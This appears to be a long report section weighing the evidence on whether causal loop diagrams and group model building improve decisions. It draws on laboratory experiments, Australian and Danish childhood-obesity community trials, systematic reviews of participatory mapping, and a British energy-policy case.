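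In a simulation, people can make a decision, see the result within minutes and correct their expectations, which they cannot do with a causal loop map. Practice in a simulator is not enough by itself, because what people learn also depends heavily on how clearly the simulator shows its structure and whether someone discusses the results with them afterwards.

### Groups that build their own map

Advocates of mapping could reply that these participants used a diagram that someone else had drawn. Group model building might help people connect a map to what they already know, because they draw it themselves.

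For a long time, almost all the evidence on whether causal diagrams improve decisions came from accounts of individual projects. In *Clients' opinions on group model-building*, Akkermans and Vennix wrote that little was known about the effectiveness of group model-building apart from anecdotes and consultants' statements that it worked, so they studied six projects. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom's review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), identified 107 cases. Such case studies typically report better understanding, better communication and more agreement. But a project also gives the group an outside facilitator and unusual time and attention, so a case study cannot show whether the map produced these benefits.

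In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues compared causal diagramming with ordinary meetings, which the case studies had not done. They had 26 groups of five business students play the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each manager had information that the others did not, and the policy that would rescue the magazine was counterintuitive. Thirteen groups built a causal loop diagram with a facilitator. The other 13 held an ordinary meeting, chaired by a student and without a whiteboard. Every group had an hour. The researchers then ran each group's decision through an existing simulation of the magazine to calculate its financial consequences.

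The groups that built a diagram did not make better decisions, and their members did not rate the quality of the reasoning, the participation or the outcome any higher. On the questions about careful reasoning, the average rating was 3.75 out of 6 with a diagram and 3.80 without.

This is the most direct test of the method described here, but it is not conclusive. With only 13 groups on each side, it could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly one standard deviation. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues point out that an hour may have been too short, because the diagram-building groups first had to learn the method and may have had little time left to compare options. The problem contained only one major feedback loop, so it may have been too simple for a diagram to help. None of the facilitators had more than medium experience.

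Students with a medium-experienced facilitator were more satisfied with the meeting than students with a less experienced one, and they rated the reasoning and participation more highly. However, their groups' decisions were not significantly better when tested in the simulation. An evaluator who used only questionnaires would have concluded that skilled facilitation improved the work.

*Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment that tried to separate the effect of the diagram from that of the discussion, again using the magazine problem. Participants either drew a causal loop diagram, received a finished one, received a finished one together with all the information, or, in the control group, received only the minutes of a meeting. According to the conference abstract, *Potential benefits of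 using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, the participants were 93 business students who worked alone and imagined that they belonged to a group. The experiment therefore did not test whether diagrams improve real discussions.

Using a diagram had no effect on how much importance the students gave to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they felt. Among those who drew their own, however, students who understood the structure better also tended to be more confident. This may be an advantage, since a group benefits if its most confident members are those who understand the problem. In one of Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments, by contrast, the more confident participants were slightly less accurate. But the link between understanding and confidence is only a correlation, and drawing the diagram did not improve understanding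 overall.

*Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2015) calls for studies of multiple cases, more research in applied settings, and more objective measures to supplement surveys. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the review found that group model building changes participants and supports consensus, but that this has yet to change practice.

### Agreement without accuracy

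Suppose five officials estimate how much a testing requirement would change the harm from AI, on a scale where negative numbers mean less harm. Their estimates are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. After a day building a map together, they all agree on −0.2. If that is the true effect, their average error has fallen from 0.12 to zero. But if the requirement would actually increase harm by 0.1, their average error is 0.3 both before and after the workshop, and the official who estimated 0, originally the closest to the truth, now has an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

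Discussion improves accuracy when people err in opposite directions, or when someone contributes information that changes the others' minds. It cannot correct an assumption that everyone shares. A survey that asks participants whether they reached a common understanding would give the same result whether the discussion had corrected their errors or left a shared one in place.

Rouwette, Vennix and Felling explain the effects of group model building partly through psychological theories of persuasion. In these theories, people sometimes change their minds because they have weighed the arguments and sometimes because of cues such as a speaker's authority or the number of people who agree. Both can produce consensus, but only weighing the arguments depends on their quality. People who have spent a day drawing a map are likely to feel that it belongs to them, which may act as another cue. Facilitators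 value this sense of ownership because it makes people more willing to carry out a decision, but it could also make them less willing to admit that an arrow on the map is wrong.

Defenders of the method argue that agreement can be useful even without new insight, because a good policy that departments refuse to carry out may achieve less than a mediocre one they all support. Some also see a map mainly as a way to help people act together, rather than to teach them the correct structure, and so think that accuracy scores measure the wrong thing.

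Some effects also seem to last. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2014), in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building*, studied workshops whose participants still seemed to think differently about the problem when evaluators returned. Scott (2017), in *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement*, combines the five best-supported explanations for such effects into a single model. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that participants often do not notice changes in their own thinking, so surveys may miss some of the benefit.

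These are reasonable defences of group model building as a way to reach agreement, but they do not show that it leads to better choices than an ordinary meeting would. Agreement also does not guarantee action. Gerritsen, Harré and colleagues (2020) report in *Community Group Model Building as a Method for Engaging Participants* that participants liked a set of workshops in New Zealand, but only three of them came to the first follow-up meeting, which produced no immediate results.

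The laboratory experiments also differ greatly from how skilled practitioners work. Gerrits and Vaandrager (2017), who ran a field experiment with a public organisation, observe in *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* that facilitators adapt the method to each setting, which makes it hard to build up evidence of what works. This is a fair explanation for the lack of evidence, but a ministry still has little basis for predicting whether its own workshop will succeed.

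### How far the results apply to AI policy

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or business students, and diagrams could help AI policymakers more or less than they helped these groups. An official who is new to AI may resemble the participants who knew nothing about diabetes and gained from a diagram. A specialist with firm views about racing or regulation may be more like those who already had views about weight. Confidence is a poor guide to which group someone belongs in. Zheng and colleagues found no relationship between people's ratings of their own knowledge and their test scores for personal finance, and a slightly negative one for diabetes.

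Education does not seem to help people use causal diagrams either. When Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information to see, those with graduate degrees got 65% of answers right with the short diagrams, compared with 78% or 79% for everyone else. The researchers speculate that highly educated people may distrust a diagram that leaves things out. The analysis was exploratory and people had chosen their own diagrams, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, a ministry should not assume that its staff will use a simple map better than the public would.

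Size is a more serious concern. The short diagrams about body weight had between two and four variables, and diagrams with 12 were on average no more helpful than having no diagram. The obesity atlas has 108. Officials have more time and more reason to take care than someone answering an online survey for three dollars, and they can ask an analyst to explain the map. These advantages could make a large map more useful than it was in the experiments, but officials would still have to work out which part of it to look at.

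A known right answer is the hardest part of these experiments to reproduce for AI policy. Researchers could score choices about diet or a magazine because they had already decided which option was best or could calculate it with a simulation. Nobody can do this for AI policy, where even the direction of an effect may depend on the strengths of causal links that no one has measured. Cutting a map down to the relevant path was the only treatment that consistently helped, but nobody can safely do that to a large AI map for the same reason.

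Evidence from real decisions would be more persuasive, but O'Neill and colleagues note that the literature seldom provides field evidence that models improve decisions. A ministry could still learn a good deal from an experiment on its own staff. The experimenters would write a small simulation of AI testing, deployment and harm, and set the strengths of its causal links so that one policy was clearly best. They would give one group of officials a causal map of the system, a second the same facts in prose, and a third an ordinary briefing. A fourth group should receive a shortened map, prepared by an analyst who has seen the full map but does not know which policy is best. The experimenters would then run each official's choice through the simulation. If the fourth group did well, it would be the first sign that a short diagram can still help when the person who prepares it does not know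 the best policy in advance.

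## Community trials of programmes that used causal maps

Public health researchers have also tried causal maps outside the laboratory, in programmes against childhood obesity in Australia and Denmark. People in these programmes draw a map and then act on it, and the researchers compare their communities with others that did not take part. The trials involve real budgets and last for years. But every programme included much more than a map, so it is hard to tell what the map contributed.

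### From a map to a list of actions

The best-documented programme is the Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity (WHO STOPS), which researchers from Deakin University ran with ten communities in south-west Victoria. *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies* (Le, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases. First, the team weighed and measured local schoolchildren and used the results to interest community leaders. Next, the leaders drew a causal loop diagram in three group model building workshops, and a local health organisation became the project's "backbone", with paid staff to coordinate it. Finally, residents chose, planned and carried out their own actions.

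Bolton, Fraser and colleagues (2022), in *Generating change through collective impact and systems science for childhood obesity prevention*, give a detailed account of one of these communities, Southern Grampians, a rural district of about 16,500 people. In August 2015 the organisers invited influential residents to breakfast at a café and showed them the new figures on local children's weight. Fourteen of them agreed in writing to become ambassadors for the project. Over the next three months:

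- Leaders met for 90 minutes to discuss "what drives children's health in Southern Grampians?" They drew graphs of how various factors had changed over time and then connected the factors with arrows. The map had 22 variables.
- At another 90-minute workshop, they corrected the map, which a researcher had tidied up in the meantime, and it grew to 53 variables.
- A half-day public meeting drew 171 people, who expanded the map to 72 variables. They heard a presentation on best practice in preventing obesity, listed as many actions as they could, and set priorities according to feasibility and likely impact.
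- At two further meetings, people joined working groups and turned the ideas into plans.

They ended up with 53 actions under 13 themes. The researchers planned to measure the children again every two years.

### Effects on children's weight and wellbeing

The main outcome in these trials is the BMI z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a child's body mass index is above or below a reference average for their age and sex. Most trials also measured quality of life with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the intervention communities than in the control communities. Negative figures for BMI z-score and positive figures for quality of life favour the programme. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

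| Trial | Intervention and control areas | BMI z-score | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO STOPS, after 2 years | 5 and 5 | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) | 2.3 (0.0 to 4.6) |
| WHO STOPS, after 4 years | 5 and 5 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.3) |
| RESPOND, after 3 years | 5 and 5 | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | 3.9 (1.0 to 6.9) |
| Healthy Together Victoria, over 2 years | 12 and 11 | −0.07 (not significant) | No significant difference |

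No trial found a reliable effect on BMI. The programmes could still be useful, since most of the intervals include worthwhile benefits as well as small harms.

In WHO STOPS, the researchers randomly chose five communities to start in 2015 and five to start in 2017. Bushfires, staff turnover and changing priorities then delayed the second five until 2019, so they served as controls for four years. *Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021) reports measurements of between 1,792 and 2,411 children aged about 7 to 12 in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019. In the intervention communities, the proportion of children who were overweight or obese fell in the first two years and rose in the next two.

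Weight changed differently over time in the two groups, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.031 for the BMI z-score). This is not evidence that the programme worked, and by 2019 the difference slightly favoured the controls.

The researchers suggested that the rebound may have happened because they had cut their support for the intervention communities by at least half after 2017. They also suggested that the good early results may have made people complacent, or that the growing number of actions may have become too many to manage. Nobody has tested these explanations, and the timing also raises doubts about whether the programme caused the early improvement. By 2017 only one of the five intervention communities had completed every stage, and the other four had only got as far as building the map. By 2019 four had completed every stage. So children's weight improved when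 most of the communities had barely started to act, and worsened once they had done more. Chance, or changes in which schools took part, may explain both the improvement and the rebound better than the actions do.

The other outcomes were more encouraging. Children in the intervention communities ate less takeaway food (P = 0.034), and their quality of life was better relative to the controls after four years. The quality-of-life difference arose mainly because scores fell in the control communities but stayed about the same in the intervention communities.

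### RESPOND and the pandemic

RESPOND, a later trial in north-east Victoria by the same university, tried to make communities less dependent on researchers. Its team used a two-day course and ten shorter sessions to train local health, education and council staff to run the mapping workshops themselves. Five local government areas were due to start in 2019 and five in 2021.

The pandemic prevented this. Every area spent at least 134 days in lockdown, the second five areas never started, and the researchers delayed the follow-up measurements until 2022. Of the 112 schools they invited, 67 took part in 2019 but only 34 in 2022. The main analysis covers the 31 schools with children measured in both years. Allender, Gaskin and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes*.

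According to the abstract, RESPOND had positive effects on BMI, but the interval runs from a fairly large benefit to a small harm. The paper's argument that a trial this small could easily miss a worthwhile effect is better supported. The trial was planned to detect a difference of 0.13, but it then lost half its schools.

The estimated benefit to quality of life was 7.4 points (3.5 to 11.2) for boys and 0.4 (−4.1 to 4.9) for girls. But in 2019 boys scored only 72.5 in the intervention areas, compared with 79.1 in the control areas. By 2022 the scores were 73.4 and 72.7, so nearly all of the boys' estimated benefit comes from the fall in the control areas. The programme may have protected boys from the strain of the pandemic, as Allender and colleagues believe. However, the same pattern would appear if the control boys had happened to score unusually high in 2019, because such a group tends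 to score closer to the average next time.

It is also unclear how much of the programme was carried out. Allender and colleagues say the intervention areas carried out some of their actions, but the Deakin Institute for Health Transformation says in its summary of the project that these areas had only just completed group model building when the pandemic halted the work. Boys in the intervention areas also drank more water, but this was one of 51 comparisons (17 outcomes, each for all children, for girls and for boys), and the researchers did not adjust for the number of tests. With 51 tests, two or three would be expected to look significant by chance even if the programme had no effect.

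### Healthy Together Victoria and the Danish trial

Healthy Together Victoria was a much larger government programme that ran from 2012 to 2016. About 170 staff in 12 communities worked with schools, workplaces, food growers, planners and sports centres. The programme encouraged "systems thinking", but its evaluators do not list causal loop diagrams among its main activities, so its results provide little evidence about maps in particular.

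The government had randomly assigned 12 communities to the programme and 11 to the comparison group. Independent researchers surveyed students aged about 13 to 16 in 2014 and 2016. Waist circumference changed by 2.0 cm less in the programme communities (0.5 to 3.5), and the share of students who had less than one sugary drink a day rose by 5.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group (0.7 to 9.9). In separate analyses of boys and girls, both effects were significant only for boys.

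These results are hard to interpret because BMI did not clearly change along with waist size. The first survey also took place a year after the programme began, so there was no true baseline. Only 15% of the schools invited in 2014 agreed to take part, and 12 schools took part in both years. The government had planned a six-year programme, but its funding ended after four.

Denmark's Generation Healthy Kids has a stronger design for testing a programme, but not for testing a map. *Generation Healthy Kids* (Thomsen, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with children aged 6 to 11. The trial assigned 12 school districts to the programme and 11 to a control group, and the programme ran from October 2023 to June 2025. *Breaking the obesity-cancer link*, a review from September 2026, lists change in children's fat mass as the main outcome and describes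 the results as pending.

The Danish researchers chose the core of the programme in advance, including school lunches and regular exercise at school. The map was meant to inform the additional activities each community would develop. If the children turn out leaner, the lunches and exercise will be at least as likely an explanation as the map.

### Mobilisation and diffuseness

The WHO STOPS communities took many actions. A year after the public meeting, people in Southern Grampians had carried out 115, and the total later passed 400. The workshop plans included free water at events and a campaign to ban sugary drinks at junior sports clubs, although people did not carry out every planned action in full. Bolton and colleagues regard the number of actions as evidence that large-scale change across many organisations is possible.

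There is good evidence that the Southern Grampians programme mobilised people. More than 100 people signed up for particular themes, and 88 organisations were involved. The programme therefore did much better on ownership than England's 2008 obesity strategy, which named a responsible agent for about a fifth of its policies.

But the plan was also diffuse in other ways. Even after people had set priorities, it contained 53 actions, ranging from making the main street car-free to putting breastfeeding stickers in café windows. Eleven came under two health education themes, and several others also consisted of information, such as newsletter inserts for parents. The published list does not rank the actions within a theme or show what would get less attention as a result. People joined the groups that suited their interests, jobs and available time. Health education for the community attracted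 23 people and physical activity in schools attracted four, a difference that reflects who came to the meeting more than what would help children most.

The time available also limits what so many actions could achieve. The local health service paid for one full-time post. If that person divided 220 working days a year equally among 115 actions, each would get less than two days. Volunteers and partner organisations did much of the work, and some actions, such as a café sticker, take very little time, but persuading a council to close a street to cars would take far longer.

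A count of actions also depends heavily on the rules for counting. Le and colleagues counted 86 actions over two years in the more active of two intervention communities, but at least 220 when they included actions for adults. They estimated that an action cost about A$9,800 on average if it reached 20 children or fewer, A$2,800 if it reached 21 to 100, and A$23,000 if it reached more than 100. These figures are rough, partly because some of the actions that reached few children were probably aimed at adults. A community could still have used such estimates to compare its options, but Le and colleagues published them in November 2026, about a decade after most of the actions took place.

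People have drawn opposite conclusions about focus from the rebound in WHO STOPS. The Victorian Department of Health's *Mobilising communities to tackle childhood obesity* concludes that communities need to build prevention into every aspect of their life. The trial's researchers thought that long projects might need regular revisions to stay narrowly focused. They also suspected that the accumulated actions had overwhelmed the people carrying them out, so advice to do more in more places seems risky.

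### Whether the actions followed the map

A programme could use its map more rigorously if people wrote down, for each action, which variable it was meant to change, which loop would then amplify or resist that change, and what they expected to observe by when. The published accounts of these trials do not describe anyone doing so.

In Southern Grampians, residents recorded each action by placing a dot on the printed map near the variable it addressed. The dots show which parts of the map had received attention, but not whether the actions changed those variables or whether any loop behaved as drawn. The map had 72 variables covering most aspects of childhood, so nearly any action could be placed somewhere on it.

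The criteria for choosing actions also came from outside the map's loops. Participants used a general framework that ranked five levels of change, from new ways of thinking and new goals at the top to changes in a system's structural elements at the bottom. It resembles the ladder that rated walkable neighbourhoods lowest when the obesity atlas team applied it, and its ranking would have been the same whatever loops the residents had drawn. Residents had also just heard a presentation on best practice, so someone who then proposed restricting sugary drinks may have got the idea from that instead of the map.

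In Le and colleagues' study, staff rated how far WHO STOPS had motivated each action, on a four-step scale from "not at all" to "entirely". These ratings are a useful attempt at attribution, but they rely on the staff's memory and cover the whole programme, so they don't isolate the effect of the causal maps.

The Danish map has only one loop, so it offers even less to anyone who wants to reason from loops. *Involving national stakeholders in a systems approach* (Ryom, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes two workshops where officials, charities, supermarket chains and sports organisations drew the map of 47 variables and proposed 31 actions. In the loop, stress increases mental challenges, which increase loneliness, which lowers self-worth. Self-worth affects wellbeing, and wellbeing reduces stress.

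Ryom and colleagues label this loop as balancing. But if higher self-worth improves wellbeing, as they seem to intend, the chain has two minus signs, so the loop is reinforcing. The mistake matters because they recommend wellbeing as a leverage point, which makes more sense if the loop is reinforcing. Nobody corrected the error in a second workshop or in a final round of comments from participants, which suggests that few people were using the loop to decide anything.

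Ryom and colleagues found the process useful for building a shared understanding, but reported a tension between using the map as a step towards action and using it to understand the system in depth. Participants placed each of their ideas on the map and assigned it to one of six themes. They chose where to act partly by asking where they had the power to change things, a sensible question that can be answered without the map's causal links.

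Some actions may work without any feedback loop. In Southern Grampians, four of the planned actions were meant to make drinking water easier to get, and girls across the WHO STOPS intervention communities drank more water (P = 0.033). If the water actions caused this, the effect ran in a straight chain from easier access to water to drinking more of it. An evaluator could test this by checking whether the increase was larger in communities that had done more to improve access to water.

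### What arrived with the map

The control communities in WHO STOPS and RESPOND received none of the programme, so the trials compare the whole package with no programme, and the map was a small part of that package. Le and colleagues estimated how the money for WHO STOPS was divided, in 2026 Australian dollars.

| Part of the programme | Average government cost per community over two years | Share |
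|---|---|---|
| Weighing and measuring children | $38,900 | 10% |
| Mapping workshops | $75,728 | 20% |
| Backbone organisation and its staff | $268,277 | 70% |

Any of these parts could affect children without the others. A school may change its canteen menu after seeing local obesity figures, and a full-time coordinator can organise a sports programme without a causal map. *System approaches to childhood obesity prevention* reports that WHO STOPS also trained residents in the method and employed a local specialist to help them choose and adapt their actions.

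Local leadership also came before the map in Southern Grampians. Planners had already decided existing efforts were not working, a neighbouring town had started a similar project, and the health service had a new chief executive who wanted to try something different. Random assignment makes such advantages equally likely in both groups, but with only five communities in each, one or two energetic leaders could still skew the comparison.

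Differences between Le and colleagues' two intervention communities suggest that staff and circumstances mattered a great deal. Both communities held mapping workshops. One kept its staff and carried out 86 actions in two years, while the other lost several staff, faced fires and floods, and carried out nine. For every dollar of government money, the first attracted 58 cents' worth of local resources and the second attracted two cents' worth. We can't tell from two communities what caused the difference, but having a map did not guarantee action.

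The intervention communities may not have done more in schools than the control communities. In 2019 Le and colleagues surveyed the principals of 13 intervention schools and 14 control schools about the staff time, materials and money they had spent on preventing obesity over the previous two years, and estimated the difference in cost to be zero. The survey relied on the principals' memory and left out activities outside schools. But schools were the most common setting for actions in the more active community, so the finding makes it harder to explain how the programme would have changed children's weight.

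Community programmes can also have small effects without using a map. Le and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of nine trials of community programmes for Australian children, which found an average effect on the BMI z-score of −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01). The early WHO STOPS result and the RESPOND result are similar in size but much less certain. Even if later trials confirmed these two results, the results would not show that mapping had improved on the usual approach.

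### A trial that would isolate the map

To measure what the map adds, researchers would need to give every community figures on its children's weight, a grant, a paid coordinator, a presentation of the evidence and the same number of workshop hours. In a randomly chosen half of the communities, people would draw a causal loop diagram and choose actions from it. In the other half, they would spend the same time comparing possible actions on expected effect, cost and feasibility. If the researchers also randomly varied which communities got a coordinator, they could learn whether a map helps only when someone is paid to follow it up.

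Children's weight would be a poor main outcome for such a trial. Suppose a complete programme lowers the average BMI z-score by 0.10 and the map accounts for half of that. A simple comparison at the end of the trial would need this many communities in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × [1 + (m − 1)r] / (m × d²)

Here d is the effect to detect (0.05), m is the number of children measured in each community, s is the standard deviation of the z-score, and r is how much more alike children in the same community are than children in general. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Allender and colleagues planned RESPOND with m = 300, s = 1.2 and r = 0.027, which makes n about 270 communities in each group. Measuring children at the start as well would reduce n, but even in the most favourable case it would stay above 50,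 compared with five in WHO STOPS and RESPOND.

A more practical trial would judge the decisions first. Each community would submit its three highest priorities, with an owner, a budget and a prediction for each. A panel that did not know which communities had drawn maps would estimate how much good the choices were likely to do for their cost. The trial would need fewer than 20 communities in each group to detect a difference of one standard deviation in the panel's scores. That is a large difference, but a smaller one might not justify the cost of the workshops. After two years, the researchers would check which actions the communities had taken and whether their predictions had come true, using direct outcomes such as how many sugary drinks a sports club sold.

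The panel's estimates could be wrong, and a map might help in ways the panel would miss, such as by keeping organisations working together. The follow-up would show some of these benefits, because communities that cooperated better should complete more of what they planned.

The same trial could include a group of communities that use a simulation. Crielaard, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the value Australian community leaders see in a system dynamics model*, asked leaders from WHO STOPS what a stock-and-flow model fitted to local data might add to a map. Their answers can show whether they would welcome such a model, but testing whether it improves their choices would require comparing the choices they make with and without it.

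## Reviews and government case reports on how maps are made and used

Few mapping projects are part of a trial, so for most of them the only evidence is what the mapmakers published. Since 2021, several teams have reviewed these publications to find out how people make and use the maps.

### What the reviews counted

Baugh Littlejohns, Hill and Neudorf (2021), in *Diverse Approaches to Creating and Using Causal Loop Diagrams in Public Health*, examined 23 articles. They wanted to use a causal loop diagram to strengthen the local response to COVID-19 in Canada, but found no review of how other researchers had made theirs. Stankov, Useche and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Loop Diagrams of Food Systems, Diet, and Obesity*, narrowed 1,370 records to 40 studies in which people with a stake in the food system had guided the drawing of the diagrams.

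Two broader reviews also include other kinds of participatory map. *The use of participatory systems mapping as a research method* (van den Akker, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) covers diseases that do not spread from person to person, such as diabetes, and their risk factors. *Participatory systems mapping* (Blake, Rigby and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest review, covers population health in general, and about three-quarters of its studies use causal loop diagrams.

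The table gives the main counts from three of the reviews. They overlap, so adding the columns together would count some studies twice.

| | Baugh Littlejohns and colleagues | van den Akker and colleagues | Blake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 23 | 57 | 123 |
| Publication dates | 2018 to March 2021 | 2000 to February 2022 | 2000 to September 2023 |
| Who made the map | Workshop groups, 11; researchers alone, 10; researchers with later comments from others, 2 | Participants, 27; participants with later changes by researchers, 13; researchers before the workshop, 18 | Researchers or moderators drew it, 52; they drew it with participants, 37; unclear, 34 |
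| Participants helped check the map | Not counted | 34 | 87 |
| Most common uses | Inform practice, 13; inform policy, 12; find leverage points, 12 | Understand a system, 30; evaluate a programme or policy, 12 | Understand an issue, 52; prepare a simulation, 35; find leverage points, 21 |
| Formal evaluation by participants | Not counted | 9 | 4 |

Mapmakers have no standard method. Almost none of the studies that van den Akker and colleagues reviewed used the same process. Researchers often draw the maps, even in participatory projects. Blake and colleagues found no study in which participants drew the map alone, and it is unclear who drew the map in more than a quarter of the papers they reviewed.

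Checking a map usually means showing it to the participants again. They can say whether it reflects what they meant, but not whether a belief they all share is true. Only 11 of the 57 studies that van den Akker and colleagues reviewed compared the map with other data, mostly interviews or scientific literature.

The projects were less practical than their intended uses suggest. Baugh Littlejohns and colleagues let each map count under several uses, and some of the 12 articles they listed under "inform policy" only stated that the map could inform policy. They found little discussion of how a map would reach policymakers. Blake and colleagues gave each study a single main purpose, and only nine of the 123 studies aimed mainly to develop or refine an intervention or policy.

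None of the three reviews counts how many maps changed a decision. The closest measure is how many projects formally asked participants what they thought of the process. Van den Akker and colleagues found nine of 57, and the larger review, by Blake and colleagues, found four of 123. The counts differ partly because the reviewers used different rules. At least two papers that van den Akker and colleagues count as having an evaluation also appear in the larger review, but not among its four. Blake and colleagues also note that some teams may have published evaluations elsewhere. Even by the higher count, about five in six projects had no evaluation.

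Where researchers did ask, participants mostly said they had learned about the problem and met people from other sectors. Their main doubt was whether the project would lead to anything, especially if powerful people had not backed it. Some found the method too complex, while others found it accessible.

Blake and colleagues give two examples of projects whose authors reported a change outside the workshop. One, on an infectious disease, led to a policy adapted to local conditions, and the other, on food and obesity, changed how local services worked. The first was one of the nine meant to develop an intervention or policy, and the second built a simulation, so both aimed to do more than understand the problem. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the argument that a map needs a further step before it can guide a choice.

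All four reviews cover only peer-reviewed articles. Officials may have drawn many maps for their own use without publishing them, and those maps could have been more or less useful than the published ones.

### Where the arrows come from

A policy-maker who wants to rely on a map needs to know what supports each arrow. In *Strengthening a Weak Link*, Jalali and Beaulieu (2023) checked whether readers could find this out from 72 articles from 2018 to 2021. Half came from *System Dynamics Review*, the field's leading journal, and the rest were among the most cited comparable articles in other journals.

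Only 44% stated plainly how the authors had produced the diagram, such as from interviews, a literature review or their own intuition. The method was fully clear in 38%, and readers could trace the source of every arrow in 25%. They could do so in 44% of the articles in *System Dynamics Review*, but in only two of the 36 other articles (6%). Jalali and Beaulieu did not apply this tracing test to maps based entirely on workshop participants' views.

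They quote a warning from John Sterman that a diagram without a basis in evidence "may create more harm by providing false confidence".

Some maps are better documented. Jalali and Beaulieu point to a 2016 map of depression that cites studies beside its arrows and a 2011 map that uses thicker arrows for stronger evidence. *Dynamics of the complex food environment underlying dietary intake in low-income groups* (2021) describes a map whose links came from 43 published reviews.

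An arrow with a citation can still be wrong. The links in that last map are associations, and two things can be associated because a third causes both. People in poor areas might live near more takeaways and also eat badly because they have little money, in which case closing the takeaways would change diets less than an arrow from takeaways to diet suggests. Jalali and Beaulieu assessed only what authors reported, so a map could pass all their tests and still be mistaken, though a reader can find the mistake if the map is documented.

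### Whether different groups draw the same map

If two competent groups draw different maps of the same problem, they may also recommend different priorities. McGlashan, Hayward and colleagues, in *Comparing complex perspectives on obesity drivers* (2018), compared the obesity atlas with a map from a community in Victoria, Australia. Local people from schools, health services, council and community groups drew that map in two 90-minute sessions, and Allender, Owen and colleagues published it in *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* (2015).

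The community's map has 114 variables and the atlas has 108. Four of the researchers compared the two by sorting the community's variables into the atlas's clusters.

| Cluster | Share of the community map | Share of the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | 38% | 16% |
| Physiology | 2% | 23% |
| Food consumption | 9% | 14% |
| Individual physical activity | 5% | 10% |
| Food production | About 15% | About 15% |

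Both maps had many arrows leading out of a variable about media or advertising, and lack of time had a large role in both. But schools and sports clubs were prominent on the community map and absent from the atlas.

The links between clusters also differed. One of the strongest on the community map, from social psychology to individual physical activity, was one of the weakest on the atlas. This link reflects the fact that people exercise more when their friends do and when exercise seems normal. Although a link's strength here is only the number of arrows between two clusters, a health department could easily take the first map as a reason to fund a campaign on social norms and the second as a reason not to.

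The two groups were mapping different problems, so the comparison does not show how much two maps of the same problem would differ. The residents were mapping what drives obesity in their own community, while the atlas's makers were explaining energy balance in the United Kingdom. The atlas team had held a workshop for physiologists, which helps explain why the atlas's physiology cluster is so large. A proper test would give several groups the same question, evidence and time, then compare the measures they recommend.

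McGlashan and colleagues suggest that the residents may have concentrated on causes they could change. A town can change its sports clubs, for example, but not its residents' genes. If so, the map is more useful to the town, but the size of a cluster reflects what people can act on as well as what causes obesity.

Experts sometimes pay more attention to the environment than the public does. In *A mental model of obesity* (2026), a survey in Ireland, Britain and the United States, the experts' top three causes were all environmental. The public also ranked an environmental cause first, the availability of unhealthy food, but its next two causes were about individuals. The difference between experts and others seems to depend on whom researchers ask and how.

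### What to do when maps disagree

Many researchers see disagreement between maps as information, and in some cases they are clearly right. A department that treats it as error will try to find the correct map or merge the maps into one. Stankov and colleagues found that maps from poorer regions of the world more often included racism, crime and imprisonment among the influences on diet and obesity. Crime may keep people from shopping or exercising in one city and hardly matter in another, so maps of the two cities could differ and both be correct.

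Disagreement between maps can also show what to measure. Suppose two groups map the earlier question of whether to require safety testing of AI systems, and only one draws an arrow from testing to deployment. On the map without the arrow, testing can only reduce harm, but on the other its overall effect is unclear. A ministry that compared the two would know to check how testing affects sales. In a merged map, the disputed arrow would look as well supported as the others.

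Mapmakers can show such disputes on the map. Blake and colleagues mention a study of commuter cycling that used dotted lines for loops where local data conflicted with what participants and the literature suggested. Most projects do less to show disagreement, and researchers reported difficulty deciding how to treat minority views in the final map.

Merging also has the drawback of leaving policymakers with many loops to choose from. *Converging perspectives on the processes exacerbating adolescent obesity* (Aguiar, 2025) combines a map drawn by adolescents with published research and comments from experts. The combined map has 27 important feedback loops: 12 about the commercial food environment, six about physical activity, four about mental wellbeing and five about social norms. Including the adolescents added their experience of stress and social pressure, which experts might have underrated,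 but a health department still has to decide which of the 27 loops to act on.

Some disagreements are about responsibility more than causes. *The role of policy actors' belief systems and interests* (2025) examines submissions on obesity policy in Australia. Most types of organisation described obesity as complex, with many causes, but emphasised different ones. A better map might not settle such a dispute, because organisations that agree on the causal links can still disagree about who is responsible.

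### Energy policy

The best-known British examples outside obesity come from the Centre for the Evaluation of Complexity Across the Nexus (CECAN), a research centre at the University of Surrey. From 2017 it worked with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy on the "energy trilemma", the problem of cutting emissions while keeping energy affordable and supplies secure. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn reported the results to the department in *A participatory systems map of the Energy Trilemma* (2018).

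The department's immediate decision was how to plan evaluations of its many energy programmes, some of which could help or undermine others. For example, if one programme subsidises insulation while another raises the price of gas, an evaluator cannot credit the whole fall in gas use to the insulation. According to CECAN's *BEIS Energy Trilemma*, the map gave the centre and the department a richer understanding of this crowded policy area.

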